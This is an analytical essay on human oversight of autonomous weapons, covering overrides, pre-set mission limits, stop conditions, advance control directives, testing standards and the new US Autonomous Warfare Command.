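Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that people can spoil a system by staying in charge of it. The title refers to a television comedy in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they hide the chocolates they can't wrap. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to be run faster.

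Hill and Gerras expect officers who face too many AI proposals to find ways to cope, perhaps by bundling dozens of decisions into one approval, accepting recommendations without checking them, or changing the settings without permission so that the software handles more cases alone. Changing the settings may do the most lasting damage, because earlier test results would no longer apply to the system in use.

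Their evidence is thin, though. They rely on psychology and on anonymous accounts of Israel's Lavender system, with no experiment on targeting staff. They also cite research in which people judged job applicants as less human after hearing that an algorithm had selected them. Officers might likewise care less about people on a machine's target list, but hiring is very different from bombing. An army could also respond to overload by locking the settings, adding reviewers or slowing the flow of targets.

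Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, makes a more general case against late overrides. Suppose intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers then see one. They might judge it by its route, its timing and how it behaves compared with other traffic. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. A tired person with seconds to decide may also be unable to handle a situation that is too new for the model.

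Santoro adds that no system can avoid both missed threats and mistaken attacks, so leaders should settle the balance between them before a battle. That seems right, since two operators shouldn't apply different standards to the same van because one is more nervous. But the rest of the argument is weaker when the soldier has separate information, such as news that a wedding party is using white vans. The system also can't use a cue that engineers could have included but left out.

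Santoro's essay supports replacing a veto over each shot with the power to halt the system, which is still an override. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in what it attacks, and step in. To do that, they would need a link to the system and a working stop command.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), also for the Modern War Institute, argues against taking people out of lethal decisions. Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to place the enemy in one spot. Ramos authorised fire on it, but the location was wrong and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos writes that AI might have flagged a contradiction in the reports, but that a person should still decide, because close combat on the ground depends on reading intent. A child crouching by a road could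 be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

The story is better evidence for giving a commander AI's help than for trusting the commander's judgment, which failed even though the commander had every advantage. Ramos also limits the claim, accepting that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. Deveraux, who argues the other side, thinks land combat is the most likely to put these weapons in morally ambiguous situations, and expects the first autonomous weapons to stay far from civilians and friendly troops. Ramos may concede too much about the air, since Patriot crews in 2003 mistook two friendly jets for missiles.

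### Rivals who accept no such limit

Drones that wait for human approval may lose to enemy drones that choose targets within a second. A state also can't easily check an enemy's promise to keep people in control, because a software update could remove the supervision without changing how the drone looks. A state that keeps the override therefore puts its soldiers at greater risk if the enemy breaks that promise.

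The need to match a rival's speed is a serious argument for giving up the override in weapons that fight other fast weapons. It is a weaker argument for a strike on a building, where a few minutes rarely matter. An army also gains nothing by copying a rival whose drones hit the rival's own troops. If both sides give up the override to keep pace, neither gains an advantage, and both have faster weapons and less control over them.

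Summers (2026) points to another drawback in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writing that the Western alliance has based its strength on moral legitimacy for eighty years. This won't persuade a crew facing a swarm, but it matters to a government that needs allies after a mistaken strike.

A state could hedge by building weapons that work with or without supervision. Deveraux describes a swarm of small drones that protects troops from enemy drones while an operator supervises it on a tablet. If the enemy is about to overrun the unit, the commander can let the swarm continue alone so the operator can fight. During a war, an army can stop using its drones' command receivers, but it can't easily add receivers to thousands of drones built without them.

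### Limits set before launch

Deptula argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that autonomous weapons can make the use of force more ethical with suitable controls. The simplest controls limit the area, duration, target type and number of engagements.

A weapon enforces an *area limit* by comparing its own position and the target's with a stored boundary. A 2018 US paper that Deveraux quotes gives the example of a weapon confined to the grounds of an enemy headquarters, whose use would be much like shelling those grounds. A *time limit* ends the weapon's search at a set hour.

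The two limits can be combined to reduce wrong strikes. Suppose ten civilian vehicles an hour cross a search area beside a road, and the software mistakes one in fifty for a missile launcher. A four-hour search would produce an average of 0.8 wrong strikes, and a one-hour search would produce 0.2. Halving the area as well might reduce that to 0.1. But if launchers are spread evenly, the drone would also find far fewer launchers.

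A *target limit* restricts what a weapon may attack. The Mark 60 CAPTOR, an American sea mine from the Cold War, rested on the seabed, listened for submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one. It did not attack surface ships. For land, Deveraux suggests allowing attacks only on tracked or armoured vehicles in some missions, since civilians rarely drive them. Another suggestion is to allow attacks on any group of three or more vehicles on a road that carries enemy supplies. This is much riskier, because it would also allow an attack on three buses.

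A *limit on engagements* caps the damage when the other limits fail. It doesn't make the first strike any more likely to be right.

### Conditions that make the weapon stop itself

Designers can also program a weapon to abandon its mission when something seems wrong. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes how the Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield if it loses contact with its operators. An armed drone might return to base when its navigation sources conflict, when its camera ices over, or when it finds many more targets than its planners expected.

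Deveraux suggests that a weapon that finds no target could request instructions from headquarters, return to base, or fly to a set area and self-destruct. Headquarters would need a digital record of every active weapon, because some could strike far away without anyone knowing.

These rules work only if the weapon can detect that something is wrong. If a drone classifies a water lorry as a launcher with 99 per cent confidence, the error will not trigger a stop. An enemy can also exploit a stopping rule, for example by setting out enough decoys to send the drone home.

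### Writing the commander's intent into software

Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that final approval comes too late, because software has already narrowed the choices. They propose that people translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that guide every step.

A constraint rules out certain actions, such as any attack within 300 metres of a hospital. Trade-offs are settled by weights, which the commander can choose calmly, days before the battle. Suppose a drone's software scores a strike as the target's value minus a weight times the expected number of civilian deaths, and the drone attacks only if the score is positive. With a target value of 10 and 0.5 expected deaths, a weight of 15 gives a score of 2.5, so the drone attacks. A weight of 25 gives −2.5, so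 it holds fire.

However, the weight only helps if the drone estimates the danger correctly. If it misidentifies a family's lorry as a launcher in empty desert, it will estimate zero civilian deaths, and even a weight of a million won't prevent the strike. A commander may also find it repugnant to assign a numerical value to civilian lives, though every decision to accept some risk to them implies one.

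Annett and Giordano's own model is more abstract. They treat a system's activity, *A*(*f*), as a range of frequencies, where *f* is how quickly something changes. Lasting aims, such as policy and the commander's intent, have low frequencies, while quick reactions to local events have high ones. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), strengthens or dampens each part, and the result, *S*(*f*), is what the system does. The weighting could keep a drone from dropping its mission at every new signal, but it is harder to see how it would prevent a mistaken strike, since correct and mistaken strikes can be equally quick. They present no test of the model.

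### Advance control directives

Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* describes how people could authorise a system's actions in advance. A team of commanders, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts works through possible situations at a human pace, then writes down which actions the system may take and what must trigger them.

The resulting *advance control directive* would describe the machine, its operating conditions, its permitted missions, the legal rules, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's, and cover safety, the recovery of damaged machines and record-keeping. During the mission, the system would compare what it senses with the planned situations and act within the directive. When contact returns, it would send back a record, and the team would revise the plan.

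Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. The chapter argues that an autonomous weapon should have such a directive if the weapon is acceptable, but it doesn't argue that any particular weapon is.

The idea is based on patients' advance directives. Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that these often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and people can't foresee enough of what will happen. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt answers that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine can't later depart from the agreed instructions. This makes the machine more obedient, but it doesn't improve the plan. Writing a directive is still valuable because it forces somebody to consider in advance what the weapon should do about a stranded ship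 or a damaged sensor.

### One mission planned in advance

The commander now issues a directive that allows the hypothetical desert drone to search a rectangle of 10 by 20 kilometres from six until seven in the morning and to attack at most two missile launchers. Intelligence officers expect no more than three launchers in that area. The table shows what each limit would do.

| Limit | An error it catches | An error it misses |
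|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the rectangle | The drone mistakes a lorry in the next valley for a launcher | The same lorry drives into the rectangle |
| Leave at seven | Families with water tanks arrive at half past seven | The two sides agree a ceasefire at half past six |
| Attack only launchers | The drone sees a bus and correctly identifies it | A water tank looks like a launcher, or a real launcher's crew is surrendering |
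| Attack no more than twice | The drone would have made a third wrong strike | Either of the first two strikes is wrong |
| Keep 300 metres from buildings on the map | A launcher is parked beside a known clinic | Doctors put up a tent clinic last night |
| Go home if satellite and camera navigation disagree | The enemy sends false satellite signals | Both methods make the same error |
| Go home if more than three launchers appear | A fault makes every lorry look like a launcher | A fault affects only one or two lorries |

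The last rule also needs an instruction to search the whole rectangle before firing. Otherwise, the drone may make both strikes before it counts a fourth launcher. However, a real launcher may fire or drive away during the search.

The seven limits would not stop the drone from attacking a single water lorry in open desert at twenty to seven if it misidentified the lorry as a launcher. Nor would they stop an attack after a ceasefire, because nothing the drone can detect would have changed. A receiver for a stop command would help in both cases if somebody learned of the problem in time and the signal got through. The limits would still prevent the attack on the families at half past seven, even if nobody was awake to stop it.

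### Is control set in advance still control?

Deveraux answers that people always control autonomous weapons, because people design the weapons, choose their missions and decide when and where to use them. This correctly places responsibility on people, but it's too easy to satisfy as a definition of control. A commander who sends a badly tested drone over a city has also chosen its mission, time and place, so the definition can't distinguish a well-controlled weapon from one used recklessly.

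Work takes a more demanding view. His paper for the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2021), offers seven principles for using autonomous weapons while preserving human judgment. In a passage Deveraux quotes, Work holds that there is enough judgment when a weapon's use follows directly from a deliberate human decision to make a lawful attack. But the desert commander decided to attack launchers, not a water lorry. War Room (2025), the Army War College's online journal, raises the moral worry that something has gone wrong when a decision to kill involves "nothing more than a target list and an on-off switch".

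People arguably control a weapon in advance to the extent that they can correctly predict what it will and won't attack. By that standard, the CAPTOR mine's users had a good deal of control if it reliably ignored surface ships, though they could not choose which submarine it sank. Someone who lays an ordinary landmine controls where it lies but not whether a soldier or a child steps on it. The desert commander has good control at six o'clock but less as the facts change, which is why the time limit matters so much.

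Devitt adds that a commander who is told only part of the truth about a weapon can't take moral responsibility for it, much as a patient's directive may be invalid if doctors gave the patient misleading information. A commander who approves a directive therefore needs to see the tests the weapon failed as well as those it passed.

### What testing would have to show

One argument against overrides is that operators make mistakes, so testers should compare the same weapon with and without an operator. Suppose the supervised version attacks the wrong object in 20 of every 1,000 trials, and the unsupervised version in 10. Testers would need about 2,300 trials of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The operators should face a realistically high number of proposals, or the test will miss the behaviour that Hill and Gerras predict. Testers should also count the real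 targets each version misses, because a version could make fewer wrong strikes just by firing less often.

They should then attack the limits by sending false navigation signals, moving landmarks and setting out decoys. Devitt gives the example of cardboard wheels that a sensor identifies as an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence. The commander can't count on a limit in war if it fails under false signals, even if it holds on a clear day.

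A military could first give up the override over open sea, against uncrewed boats, and then allow harder missions as the system's record grows. Deveraux proposes certifying operators and keeping a database of mishaps like the one for military aviation, and thinks at least one serious incident is inevitable. There is no sign that anyone has published a comparison of this kind for a weapon in service, so the claim that operators make good systems worse is plausible but unproven.

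### The US move towards autonomous forces

The United States is building large autonomous forces before these questions have answers. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2026, a senator said US forces in Iran had just used one-way attack drones in combat for the first time. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* reports that the fiscal 2027 budget allocates $53.6 billion to the Pentagon's "Drone Dominance" programme.

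On 30 September, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a four-star officer will lead it, and the Pentagon hopes to establish it by 1 October 2027 with help from Congress. Each armed service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

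A team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West and Max Strasiser, is preparing the command. West and Strasiser wrote on 30 November that the command should reach initial operation by the same October date, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). They plan to propose a commander to President Trump by 7 January. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, they wrote, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". They describe the command's mission as to build affordable uncrewed forces quickly and "deliver persistent combat power".

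Vincent's accounts of the announcement and the memo mention no rule on how people will supervise the command's weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons still applies, including senior review for most weapons that select their own targets. The clearest official statement on the wider question came earlier, in November 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, said that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force", as Hill and Gerras report. Hicks was promising that someone would answer for an attack, and a weapon without an override could satisfy that promise.

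The command could make supervision better or worse. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the command's planners will judge success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a working solution. That measure would reward a team for fielding a drone early, but not for spending another month testing whether it stays inside its boundary. West and Strasiser also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", so they are aware of the risk.

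However, Deveraux wanted a single organisation to be responsible for training and doctrine for these weapons, and the new command could be that organisation. The services are due to create new careers in robotics. If the training covers setting limits and reading test results as well as operating drones, it could produce the certified planners that advance control depends on.
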